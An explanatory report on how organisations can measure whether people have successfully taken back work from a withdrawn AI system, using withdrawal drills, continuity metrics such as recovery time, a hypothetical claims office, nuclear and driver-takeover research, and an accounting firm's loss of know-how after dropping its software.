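# Measuring whether a function has been successfully reclaimed from an AI system

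## What it means to take a function back from an AI system

Reclaiming a function from an AI system means having people do the work that the system had been doing, without using that system. An organisation might need to do this because a supplier withdraws a model, a regulator orders it shut down, a fault turns up, or the organisation changes its mind about how much to delegate. Few people have tried to measure how well such a handover goes, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from two older fields. Business continuity is the planning that keeps an organisation's work going through fires, floods and computer failures. Operational resilience, a related field developed by financial regulators, starts with the services customers rely on and then considers what is needed to deliver them.

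AI now does enough ordinary work to make the problem a practical one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. Most of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

### Permission and ability

An organisation that delegates a job to an AI system normally keeps a contractual right to take it back, along with administrator access to the system. Neither ensures that anyone can then do the job.

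Lawyers have mostly worked on the permission to stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) asks who should hold the legal power to interrupt an AI agent, what should trigger it, how others may contest it, and who is liable when the stop is wrongful. An organisation could have good answers to all of these questions and still find the power impractical to use. The article quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt's remark that shutdown may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings, and much of the difficulty is that nobody does the system's work afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still lack a workable alternative. For them, the test is whether delegation can be reversed in practice, and a nominal right to withdraw does not establish that.

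*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is control in practice. Real authority goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs off options that an AI system has drawn up keeps the formal authority but may have lost much of the real authority. The same distinction applies to withdrawing the system. If nobody on the staff still knows how to decide an insurance claim, switching off the claims system would mean that claims stop being decided, so a manager's threat to do it isn't credible.

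This is why the ability to do without the system matters to anyone who wants delegated authority to stay revocable. A right to revoke is an effective check only while people can realistically use it. Someone who discovers a fault in March but cannot do without the system until new staff are trained in September will put up with the fault until then. This ability can also decline without anyone choosing it. As *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) observes, a person may remain formally "in the loop" while the practical capacity to supervise or recover changes over time.

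This does not mean that people should stay able to do everything. The same paper argues for "governable dependence", which an organisation can observe and which spares the human capacities it still needs, and it accepts that people can delegate some functions with little consequence. A firm that can no longer transcribe its own meetings by hand, for example, has not lost much. The case for measurement applies to functions that an organisation relies on being able to take back. Whether it can do so is a factual question, and somebody ought to check. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists on paper without resources is not a control, and calls a human fallback without staff, competence and practice "fictional".

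### Functions and drills

Any check has to start by defining what people are supposed to take back. A *function* here is a defined piece of work with an output that others depend on, such as deciding insurance claims. The term is similar to, but broader than, "business service" as used by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers. In its supervisory statement on operational resilience, the PRA counts only services to an identifiable user outside the firm, and treats internal work as part of what delivers them. Its example is a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it. If an AI system did only the clearing and was then removed, clearance would be the function people had to reclaim, even though the customer would see only that the trade had not gone ahead.

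A *withdrawal drill* is a planned exercise in which an AI system stops doing a function and people run it without that system. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests that workplaces do something similar by removing the tool for a while and checking whether the workflow continues safely. The paper also warns that the capacity to fall back is eroding if output with the tool rises while *unaided performance* (how well people do the task without the AI system) weakens.

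A function counts as *reclaimed* when people are running it at or above the *minimum service level*, without the withdrawn AI or a substitute for it. The minimum service level is the lowest volume and quality of output that is acceptable during a withdrawal. People don't have to match the AI system for a drill to succeed, as long as they reach this level. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, has a near equivalent, the "minimum business continuity objective", which the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary defines as the minimum level of services or products acceptable to the organisation.

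That last condition is hard to apply in some cases. A claims handler who works with a database and a spreadsheet is clearly still doing the work, unlike one who pastes each file into a different language model and signs the output. A handler who reads another model's summary and then decides alone is harder to classify. The handler never weighs what the summary leaves out, so the model has done some of the judging. No definition will settle every case of this sort, but the organisers of a drill can at least list in advance the tools that stay on, and treat anything that does part of the judging as a substitute.

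### Four outcomes

Once the AI system stops, people may run the function, another AI may run it, the organisation may safely suspend it, or it may fail. From the outside, the first two outcomes can look identical, and so can the last two.

Shelby rightly distinguishes substitutability from manual fallback, since a firm may have either without the other. Swapping in a second AI is a good response to a supplier's outage, and often the cheapest, but a poor one when the reason for the withdrawal also applies to the replacement. This would happen if both models shared a flaw, or if the organisation doubted that any AI should make these decisions.

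Suspension is sometimes the right choice. The PRA accepts that a firm may do more harm by keeping a service going through a disruption than by suspending it, for instance when it cannot vouch for the underlying data. A suspension is safe when somebody has chosen it, the people who depend on the output know about it, and the work can wait. Routine correspondence can usually wait a week, but emergency triage cannot wait an hour. Even a well-run suspension does not show whether people could do the work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "takeoverability" for whether a newly authorised person can establish the current state of things, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore service. The paper treats a system's ability to wait in a controlled state while the responsible person is away as a separate property, and an organisation may be very good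 at this but very bad at taking over.

Every other outcome counts as failure, including failures that nobody notices at first. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps scoring every application on time, with every availability indicator green, while its scores become less accurate. The function has also failed if hurried staff clear the day's files but their work falls below the minimum for quality.

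A single withdrawal may pass through several of these states. For example, the function might be suspended on Monday, with people doing the work at half speed by Wednesday. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016), in *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, advise describing recovery as a gradient, because different parts of a system come back at different times. That is sound advice for a drill's log, but "reclaimed" still has to be a threshold, because otherwise no attempt to reclaim a function could count as a failure.

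### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many organisations lost access to an AI system at once. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

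According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after general access had been off for nineteen days. Bove (2026) reported the return the same day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

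Older Claude models remained available throughout the shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that the order did not affect Claude Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026), which had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, told users that they could still use Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Most customers therefore had an obvious replacement, and at least one supplier switched them to it. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, describes how Cosmic, a company that sells content-management software, automatically moved every agent and workflow that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Spiro reports "zero downtime" and no action by customers. When Fable 5 came back, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless somebody switched them.

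This succeeded in keeping the work going, but the customers had substituted one AI for another and had not reclaimed the work. Because nobody had to try doing it themselves, the episode doesn't show whether they could have.

The substitution also depended on luck. The government had acted on a report of a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If officials had applied their reasoning evenly, Cosmic's fallback might have become unavailable on the same evening as the model it replaced. Cosmic's routing doesn't reduce that risk, because it picks the best available model from the same provider.

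The suspension is good evidence that access to a model can end within hours and without warning, but it offers little evidence about human skill, in either direction. The models had been out for only three days, which is too short a time for anyone to forget a trade. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) found plenty of frustration, but Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser it quoted, described companies that were still testing defensive workflows and learning what such models could do. Better evidence about skill would come from losing a model that had run a function for two years, with no related model available to replace it.

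### The standard measures

Continuity planners use four standard lengths of time to describe a disruption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three of them in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010). The fourth, work recovery time, comes from *DR Capability Considerations*, a disaster recovery guide from CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programme Medicare.

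- The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is how far back in time the last usable record may lie when work restarts. If the last backup ran at 03:00 and the system fails at 09:00, six hours of records are gone. In ordinary use the RPO states how much data an organisation can bear to lose.
- The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest time a system may be unavailable before the effect on other systems, and on the work they support, becomes unacceptable.
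- *Work recovery time* (WRT) is the longest time staff should need, once the system is back, to verify that the system and its data are intact.
- *Maximum tolerable downtime* (MTD) is the total outage that the system's owner is willing to accept for the process as a whole.

On a line, they fit together like this:

```
last usable copy      disruption          system back        work resumes
       |------- RPO -------|------- RTO -------|------- WRT -------|
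                           |----------------- MTD -----------------|
```

The recovery time objective (RTO) normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD). NIST explains that staff need time to reprocess data after the system returns, and that time counts toward the MTD.

An *impact tolerance* is set for a service, whereas an RTO is usually set for a system. The PRA defines it as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". It must include a length of time and may include other measures. For example, a firm might decide that it will not accept less than a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a certain period. The firm sets the tolerance by assuming the disruption has happened, regardless of cause or likelihood, and then chooses RTOs and RPOs that keep the service within it. Regulators also use these tolerances in other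 ways, which are relevant to who should set the thresholds for a drill.

### A hypothetical claims office

All these measures except the impact tolerance come from settings where a system breaks and is then restored. A withdrawal drill deliberately removes the system and replaces it with people, who work more slowly and have different knowledge. An invented example shows how this affects the measures.

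Take a hypothetical insurance claims office. An AI system there decides 1,000 claims a day, and 1,000 new claims arrive each day. At 09:00 on a Monday the office withdraws the system for five days. Every day counts as a working day, so the system returns at 09:00 on Saturday, by which time 5,000 more claims have come in. (Five days is a choice made for the example. One current proposal would have institutions show that they can run for 72 hours without AI.)

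In an ordinary outage, if the AI system crashes at 09:00 and engineers restart it at 13:00, the office has met an RTO of four hours. The system then decides claims at its old rate and accuracy. In the drill, the system still works but is switched off, and people have to take over. There is no single moment of recovery, because people arrive unevenly, someone has to find them and give them access, and their first decisions will be slow. The *time to resume* therefore replaces the RTO. It runs from the withdrawal until people hold the function steadily at the minimum service level, so one good hour on Monday afternoon would not be enough.

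Work recovery time has the same problem. CMS uses the term for the time spent checking systems and data, but claims handlers in the hypothetical office would also have to learn, or relearn, how to decide claims.

The RPO can be more misleading, because a complete record may still be unusable. Suppose the hypothetical office has a half-finished claim, and its database holds every document, a fraud score of 0.82, and a letter asking the claimant for a second invoice. The file doesn't record why the AI system asked for the invoice, so the handler has to restart the claim, even though the office has lost no data and has met the strictest possible RPO.

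The meaning of backlog also changes. The Business Continuity Institute's glossary (BCI, 2017) defines it as work that accumulates while a system is unavailable and needs processing once the system is available again. In that case, the system returns with its full capacity to clear the backlog. During a withdrawal, *backlog* is work that has arrived since the withdrawal and that nobody has completed, and the people who must clear it must also keep up with new claims. NIST allows for manual processing but calls it "typically acceptable for only short-term disruptions", and the last phase of its plan returns the original system to normal operation.

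None of the four lengths of time covers quality. Planners could leave it out because a restored system makes the same mistakes it made the week before, but people who take over from an AI system make different ones.

The impact tolerance carries over best because it applies to the service whatever the cause of the disruption, and it can include measures of volume and quality as well as time. However, it also applies regardless of who does the work. If the hypothetical office sent its claims to another company's model at 9:01 on Monday, and that model decided them as well as the old one had, the office would stay within any impact tolerance it could reasonably have set without having reclaimed anything. The log of a drill therefore has to record who or what decided each claim.

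## How long it takes people to resume the work

People take over from an AI system gradually, so the *time to resume* depends on which moments count as the start and the end. Two organisations that ran identical drills could honestly report very different times, such as half an hour and two days.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In the hypothetical claims office, the organisers of the drill switch off the AI system at 09:00 on Monday without telling the staff. A handler notices at 09:10 that no decisions are coming through, and the duty manager declares a withdrawal at 09:30. By 10:00 the office is in a safe holding state: automatic payments have stopped, new claims are collecting in a single queue, and claimants know to expect a delay. The team that will do the work has assembled by 13:00, and it makes its first correct decision at 11:00 on Tuesday. From 09:00 on Wednesday until the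 drill ends, it decides 400 claims a day, the minimum service level in this example.

| Clock starts when | Safe holding state (Mon 10:00) | First correct decision (Tue 11:00) | Steady output (Wed 09:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the system stops (09:00) | 1 h | 26 h | **48 h** |
| staff notice (09:10) | 50 min | 25 h 50 min | 47 h 50 min |
| the manager declares a withdrawal (09:30) | 30 min | 25 h 30 min | 47 h 30 min |
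| the team has assembled (13:00) | already reached | 22 h | 44 h |

The time to resume in this drill is 48 hours. The clock should start when the system stops, because claimants are waiting from then on, even if nobody in the office has noticed. Starting it at the manager's declaration would take only half an hour off the figure here. But if the system stopped at 18:00 on a Friday in an office that closes at weekends, nobody would notice for 63 hours, and a clock that started on detection would leave those hours out.

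If managers decide on Thursday to switch the system off on Monday, the clock still starts on Monday, but the log should record the four days' notice. A team that has had four days to prepare, for example by finding its passwords, will look faster than one that had no notice.

Research on self-driving cars shows that an unclear starting point can make a lot of data unusable. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. They discarded 18 publications that defined the interval differently or described it unclearly, and another 16 that gave drivers two cues at different moments. In one of these 16, the obstacle came into view three seconds before the alarm, so it was unclear which cue the drivers were responding to. The same problem arises when office staff hear a rumour on Friday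 about Monday's drill.

The choice of end point matters far more. Reaching a safe holding state only suspends the work, and a first correct decision shows only that somebody can do it once. The 48-hour figure uses steady output as the end point, so the test needs a rule for what counts as steady. The minimum of 400 claims in an eight-hour day works out at 50 an hour. If the rule required only one hour at that rate, and the handlers picked out easy files and cleared 55 between 14:00 and 15:00 on Tuesday, the office would count as having resumed after 29 hours. The organisers should therefore fix a holding period in advance, such as two full working days that each meet the minimum, and have staff take claims in order of arrival. Once a run of days qualifies, they can date the resumption from the start of that run.

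These are elapsed hours. If the office works from 09:00 to 17:00, only 16 working hours had passed by Wednesday morning. Both figures belong in the log, but elapsed time is the one to report because claimants also wait overnight.

### Where the time goes

A manager can't tell from a total of 48 hours what to fix, so the log should also divide the interval into stages. The last column gives the times for the hypothetical office.

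| Stage | What to log | Common causes of delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the system stopped; who realised first, and how | No alarm for missing output | Mon 09:00–09:10 |
| Decide | Who declared the withdrawal, and whom they consulted | Nobody on shift has the authority; people hope the system will come back | 09:10–09:30 |
| Assemble staff | Each call and each arrival; the work each person left | Leave, other duties, one specialist whom everybody needs | 09:30–13:00 |
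| Obtain access and tools | Each request for a login or document, and when it arrived | Expired accounts; permissions that only the AI system held | 13:00–16:00 |
| Rebuild a picture of the situation | When the team could list the open, urgent and half-finished cases | Scattered records; decisions without reasons | 16:00–Tue 10:00 |
| Produce | Each completed item and who decided it | Old manuals; long checks on the first cases | Tue 10:00–11:00 |
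| Stabilise | Output and errors, hour by hour | Fatigue, shift changes, hard cases left until last | Tue 11:00–Wed 09:00 |

Stages will overlap in a real drill, since some people get their logins while others are still travelling. If the log records the time of each event, evaluators can sort the events into stages later.

Elapsed time can be a misleading guide to which stages need improvement, because it includes hours when nobody is working. Rebuilding the picture was one of the slowest stages by elapsed time, but only two of its 18 hours were working hours, and the rest fell overnight. Assembling the staff took 3.5 working hours and getting them access took three. Those two stages took two fifths of the working time, and nobody had opened a claim by the end of them. A call-out list and working passwords would help this office more than a better briefing would.

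Staffing delays are easy to miss in a written plan, which can name a competent person who is busy elsewhere. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* recommends recording how long a difficult case takes to reach the right person. It also warns that a team may look well coordinated while every hard case goes to the same specialist. The result of a drill may then depend entirely on when that specialist is available.

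Rebuilding the picture is hard in a different way, because the system often stops at the moment when the situation is most confusing. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice in its airspeed sensors produced conflicting readings and the autopilot disconnected, at night and in a storm, leaving the pilots with a stream of error messages. An AI system that an organisation withdraws because of a fault may likewise leave behind records that nobody can trust. (How much of the unfinished work people can pick up needs a measure of its own.)

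### Time required and time available

Knowing that a team needs 48 hours to resume the work is useful only if we also know how much time it has. Nuclear regulators have a well-developed way of comparing the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that calls for a human factors review. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), usually cited as NUREG-1852, explains how to assess such actions during a fire, when operators may have to leave the control room to do things like open a valve by hand.

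The NRC calls an action *feasible* if people can complete it in the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so dependably under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

The method puts the whole response on one line:

```
T0 fire detected      T1 diagnosed        T2 action complete       T3 too late
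      |---- diagnosis ----|---- carrying out ----|---- margin ----|
```

The time up to T2 is measured in a demonstration, while T3 comes from an analysis of how the fire and the reactor would behave. T2 plus the margin must not exceed T3. The clock starts at detection, although the fire may already have been growing unnoticed. This is defensible because late detection leaves less time before T3, so the delay is still accounted for. An office that started its clock at detection would have to shorten its impact tolerance by the delay before detection, so it would be simpler to start when the system stops.

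The time people have to resume the work depends partly on design. A 1997 NRC notice describes a plant where operators had to take more than ten manual steps after an alarm for low water in a tank. The water level that triggered the alarm left them a known amount of time to complete those steps. Raising such a level gives people more time, even if they work no faster. An early warning that an AI model is about to become unavailable would also give office staff more time.

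For the demonstration, the plant picks one established crew at random and gives it the smallest staff the plan allows. The crew works through the whole response, from the first indication of fire to the check that the action has had its effect, and the plant times each part. The NRC warns against "preconditioning", such as gathering the tools beforehand, loosening a valve wheel that is usually stiff, or choosing only among crews that have just trained. People should start where they would normally be, and anyone who would have to finish another task first should do so. If a step is too dangerous to perform during the demonstration, the plant estimates how long it would take, preferably by timing it when it is safe, such as during a shutdown. If the crew cannot finish in time, the action is not feasible, and the plant must change it or protect the equipment some other way.

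Nearly all of this would work in an office. The organisers can draw handlers from the ordinary rota instead of asking for volunteers, and they can choose not to renew expired passwords.

The NRC accepts that it may be impractical for every crew to perform the demonstration in each training cycle. It therefore adds extra time to allow for differences between crews in strength, memory, teamwork and response to pressure, and for conditions that a demonstration leaves out, such as smoke and jammed doors. In 2004 a panel of six experts tried to estimate how much extra time is needed. Their work suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so that an action that took 15 minutes would need 30 minutes available. The NRC later dropped the rule that the panel was meant to support, and published the exercise as an illustration, with a warning that analysts need not always use a factor of two.

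Suppose the hypothetical office has an impact tolerance of 72 hours. Its 48-hour result shows that reclaiming the function is feasible, with a margin of 24 hours, or half the demonstrated time. Doubling the demonstrated time would require 96 hours, which exceeds the tolerance. The nuclear evidence doesn't show whether a margin of half is enough for insurance claims.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) addresses the same problem in a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. An earlier edition set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could rely on operator action. ANS said that these intervals were not meant as a basis for the actual times in procedures or training. Before convening its panel, the NRC looked for data in the standard but found it too broad, and probably too cautious, for most of the fire actions it was considering. The current edition, *Time Response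 Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits on manual actions. An office should also track its time limits, since staff, software and access rules all change after a drill.

The method takes effort, and parts of it are open to interpretation. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle. In comments from January 2008 in another NRC document, reviewers asked what "all available qualified crews" means and what should happen when a validation gives unacceptable results. Kim and colleagues (2021) observed that human reliability analysts still had no explicit guideline for determining either the time required or the time available.

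### Drivers taking back control

Driving research has far more data on handovers, though over much shorter periods. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until the driver has to take over because of an alarm or a hazard, and researchers time the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with most at the fast end and a long tail of slow ones.

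Several of the causes of delay have counterparts in an office. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time, and those who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster. Drivers who had more time available took about 1.4 seconds longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast people can act and how fast they think they need to.

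Practice and advance warning make a team look faster in a drill than it would be in a real withdrawal, while a team that knows it has five days may take its time. The log should therefore record how many drills the team has done, what it knew beforehand and what deadline it had. Sherry and Bashatah make a similar complaint about aircraft certification, which assumes that a pilot reacts to a malfunction within three seconds. They trace the figure to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know exactly which malfunction is coming, while a pilot on a routine flight expects none.

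Researchers score the quality of a takeover as well as its speed, because a fast takeover can be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or swerved violently. Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are fully attentive to the road. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as they would in ordinary driving. Their own study put eight professional driving assessors in a car that only appeared to drive itself. The researchers concluded that an examiner should judge how well a driver anticipates conflicts and manages the transition, as well as how the driver reacts to the alarm.

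Measuring time alone can also hide the benefit of a good tool. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts pointing towards the hazard did not shorten the average takeover, but noted that they might still improve its quality. AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which a flashing box drew drivers' attention to a mirror when a second hazard, another vehicle, was about to enter their blind spot. Drivers with the box were less likely to hit that vehicle. This is weak evidence because the experiment had only 12 participants, but it concerns collisions, which matter more than takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also examines lane position and crash rates after the takeover.

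The measured recovery time should end only when the work meets the minimum for both quality and volume. If only volume counted, a claims office could reach 400 decisions a day fastest by approving every claim.

### From seconds to days

Driver takeover times, which are measured in seconds, can't be converted into the hours a claims team would need. A driver is already in the seat, with the controls in reach and the road in view, and so spends almost no time on assembling staff and obtaining access, which took 6.5 of the hypothetical office's 16 working hours. Takeover time also ends with the driver's first action, so it corresponds at best to the office's first decision and doesn't measure whether people can keep output steady for days, through tiredness and changes of shift. Most drivers in these experiments had presumably driven recently, whereas claims handlers may not have decided a claim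 for a year (loss of skill between drills is a separate problem).

The nuclear work is a closer comparison because it involves teams, travel, tools and periods of minutes or hours. But its operators follow written procedures for specific actions and can usually check at once whether an action has worked, whereas a wrong decision on a claim may go unnoticed for months. The time limits also differ because a reactor's behaviour largely determines T3, while an office sets its own impact tolerance and may be tempted to make it generous.

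The rules for timing apply to office work much better than the numbers do. An office can adopt the fixed starting point, the randomly chosen crew and the separate score for quality without assuming that its staff behave like drivers or reactor operators. It would need that assumption to adopt 2.72 seconds or a margin of two. Only repeated withdrawal drills can provide figures for office work, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* describes the evidence specific to AI as still emerging.

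### Slow drills and unfinished ones

Averaging the results of several withdrawals can obscure the slow ones, which cause the harm. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about driving, where the risk of collision depends on the outliers.

A formula from nuclear risk analysis shows how large the difference can be. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives it for the chance that a crew has not responded within a time T:

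```
P(no response by T) = 1 − Φ( ln(T / T½) / σ )
```

T½ is the median response time, σ measures how widely crews vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the hypothetical office's times to resume followed this pattern, with a median of 48 hours and a σ of 0.5, the mean would be about 54 hours. An office that planned for 54 hours would overrun two times in five. Nine withdrawals in ten would be over within about 91 hours, the 90th percentile, which is a much better figure to compare with an impact tolerance. However, the σ is invented, and no one has shown that office teams fit the curve.

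No office will run enough drills to estimate a slow percentile directly. It would need 29 to be 95% sure that the slowest one lay beyond the 90th percentile. Sherry and Bashatah suggest that fewer than one run in a thousand should finish too late, and confirming that by trial alone would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. They propose simulating the procedure step by step instead. An office could do something similar by testing its call-out list and its logins on ordinary afternoons and combining the times. It should not treat the stages as independent, though, because a team short of people will probably be slow at all of them. With only a few drills, an office should report the slowest result and the number of drills, and keep a margin, as the NRC does.

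Some drills will end before people have resumed the work. Zhang and colleagues point out that driving studies left out the equivalent cases, drivers who never reacted, which makes the published averages too low. Suppose the hypothetical office has run five drills of five days each. In four, it resumed the work after 30, 41, 48 and 70 hours. In the fifth, it had still not resumed when the system came back at 120 hours. Leaving out the fifth drill gives a mean of 47 hours. Entering it as 120 hours gives a mean of 62, which is still too low because the team would have needed longer. The correct entry is "more than 120 hours". The median is then 48 hours, and the slowest result is more than 120.

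Statisticians call such a result *censored* and have standard methods for combining censored results from drills of different lengths. At each point in time, these methods count only the drills still running. They assume that the drills that stopped early would have gone on much like the others. A manager who calls off a drill after 20 hours because it is going badly breaks that assumption, so the log should record who ended the drill and why.

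## How much of the unfinished work people can pick up

A team can reach the minimum service level while throwing away everything the AI system had begun. In the hypothetical claims office, handlers could start every half-finished file over and still decide 400 claims a day. The time to resume would be the same 48 hours, but claimants would have to send their documents again, and any sound work already in the files would have to be redone.

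Organisers can measure this loss by adapting the recovery point objective (RPO). They would identify the last record that lets someone who did not do the original work continue it, and measure how old that record is at the moment of withdrawal.

Suppose the hypothetical office copies its database continuously, so it loses no data when the system stops at 09:00 on Monday. The system writes a plain-language summary of each open claim every night at 02:00, but for the rest of the day it stores its working notes in a format that nobody can read. Staff can therefore pick up the work only as it stood seven hours earlier.

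### Data, reasons and know-how

Backups protect an organisation against missing data, but they don't supply the reasons for the AI system's decisions, such as why it asked a claimant for a second invoice. Staff can also lack know-how if the system performed a step that no manual mentions and no employee remembers. Better logging would help preserve the reasons, but it would do little for someone who didn't know how to act on the log.

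| What is missing | In the hypothetical office | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nobody can read the notes made between 02:00 and 09:00 | Age of the last record a person can use |
| Reasons | Nobody can tell why a letter asks for a second invoice | Share of open claims that staff continue without starting again; time to reconstruct one claim |
| Know-how | The system compared repair bills with a regional price list, and staff never knew | Number of steps that staff leave out when they list what the system did |

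An AI system can also leave promises, scheduled actions and permissions in effect after it stops. In the hypothetical office, it has promised 40 claimants a decision by Wednesday, scheduled 12 letters that will close a claim unless the claimant replies, and given another program permission to approve small claims. Staff have to find these 53 items and then honour, cancel or take over each one. If they list 45 on Monday and learn of the other eight when claimants complain, the log should show both numbers, but the eight matter more because nobody was managing them.

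The checklist that Frimpong (2026) proposes in *AI Debris* for withdrawing AI systems would make this search easier. One of its first steps is to "freeze the decision footprint", which means archiving the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and snapshots of the data before anyone changes them. The checklist also includes checking whether the organisation's workflow still assumes the system's outputs exist.

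### Three hundred open claims

At 09:00 on Monday, the hypothetical office has 300 open claims that the AI system has begun but not decided. Staff continue 210 of them and restart the other 90 (30%).

That figure depends on what counts as continuing a claim. One reasonable rule is that a handler continues a claim by building on the work in the file, and restarts it by going back to the claimant's original submission. The denominator should include all 300 claims. If the drill ends before staff have opened some of them, the log should list those separately, since handlers may have left the most confusing files until last.

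An office that can't spare the staff to work through all 300 could draw a random sample. If handlers restarted 15 claims out of 50, the best estimate would again be 30%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. That range is narrow enough to show that the office has a problem, but too wide to show a small improvement between two drills.

The share is also easy to inflate. A handler who trusts every fraud score and sends every pending letter will be counted as continuing all 300 claims without understanding any of them. Handlers should therefore write a sentence explaining why the next step is right before they take it, and a colleague should check some of these explanations against the documents.

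Reconstruction time shows how much effort the 30% figure conceals. The clock starts when a handler opens the file, and stops when the handler can explain what has happened, what is outstanding and what to do next. Suppose this takes 12 minutes for each of the 210 claims that staff continue, and that they spend 20 minutes on each of the other 90 before giving up. That comes to 42 hours plus 30, or 72 hours of staff time, before anyone has moved a claim forward. (The restarted claims then need processing from the beginning, which also slows the clearing of the backlog.)

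### An accounting firm that dropped its software

The best-documented case of people taking back work from an automated system comes from a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls AccComp. From 2008, AccComp used specialised software to account for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software, a conventional program, calculated how much value the assets lost each year and produced the tax reports. Accountants had previously done this work by hand, and the software did it almost perfectly for seven years. In 2015, managers who wanted a single system for the whole firm replaced it with a general accounting package that lacked these functions.

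The accountants then had to do the work in spreadsheets. Some had forgotten how, and one had never done it by hand. Worse, the staff did not know everything the software had been doing. National rules let a company record different depreciation in its accounts and in its tax return, and somebody has to allocate the difference to the assets. The software had done this automatically, and after the switch nobody did it because nobody knew it was necessary.

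Before the switch, the accountants told managers what they wanted from the new system, according to an earlier report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). Managers ignored some of these requests, but the accountants also couldn't name all the features they needed. One recalled that the allocation function had been dismissed as a "luxury feature".

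The error surfaced months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets did not match. By then, according to the 2018 report, two years of allocations were missing. The one accountant the firm had assigned to keep up with the rules had left soon after the decision to drop the software. When the head of the unit asked another accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

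AccComp first had to hire consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. Meanwhile, the accountants opened old client records in an offline copy of the software and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had reached its figures. They studied tax law and the software's manual, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals of their own. Managers made training compulsory, where it had been optional for most of the accountants. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch.

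AccComp would have scored well on most continuity measures. It kept its data, and its accountants kept producing reports, so a five-day drill that counted only output would probably have revealed no problem. The reasons behind the calculations were also available, through a software function that the accountants rarely used. But the accountants lacked know-how, including the knowledge that a step existed.

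A simple test might have caught this. Before a drill, staff could list everything they think the system does, and the organisers could check the list against the system's specification or with its supplier. At AccComp, this check would have revealed the missing allocation step. The test is harder to run on an AI model that nobody has fully specified, but the organisers can still compare the list with a sample of the model's logged actions.

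The case is limited to one firm and 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom had done this work both with and without the software. The researchers didn't count how many client accounts the staff could continue, so the case shows how know-how is lost, but not how often.

### Does working alongside an AI system help?

Experimental evidence suggests that people who supervised an AI system may not know its work well enough to continue it, even though organisations may expect them to. Most of this evidence comes from programming.

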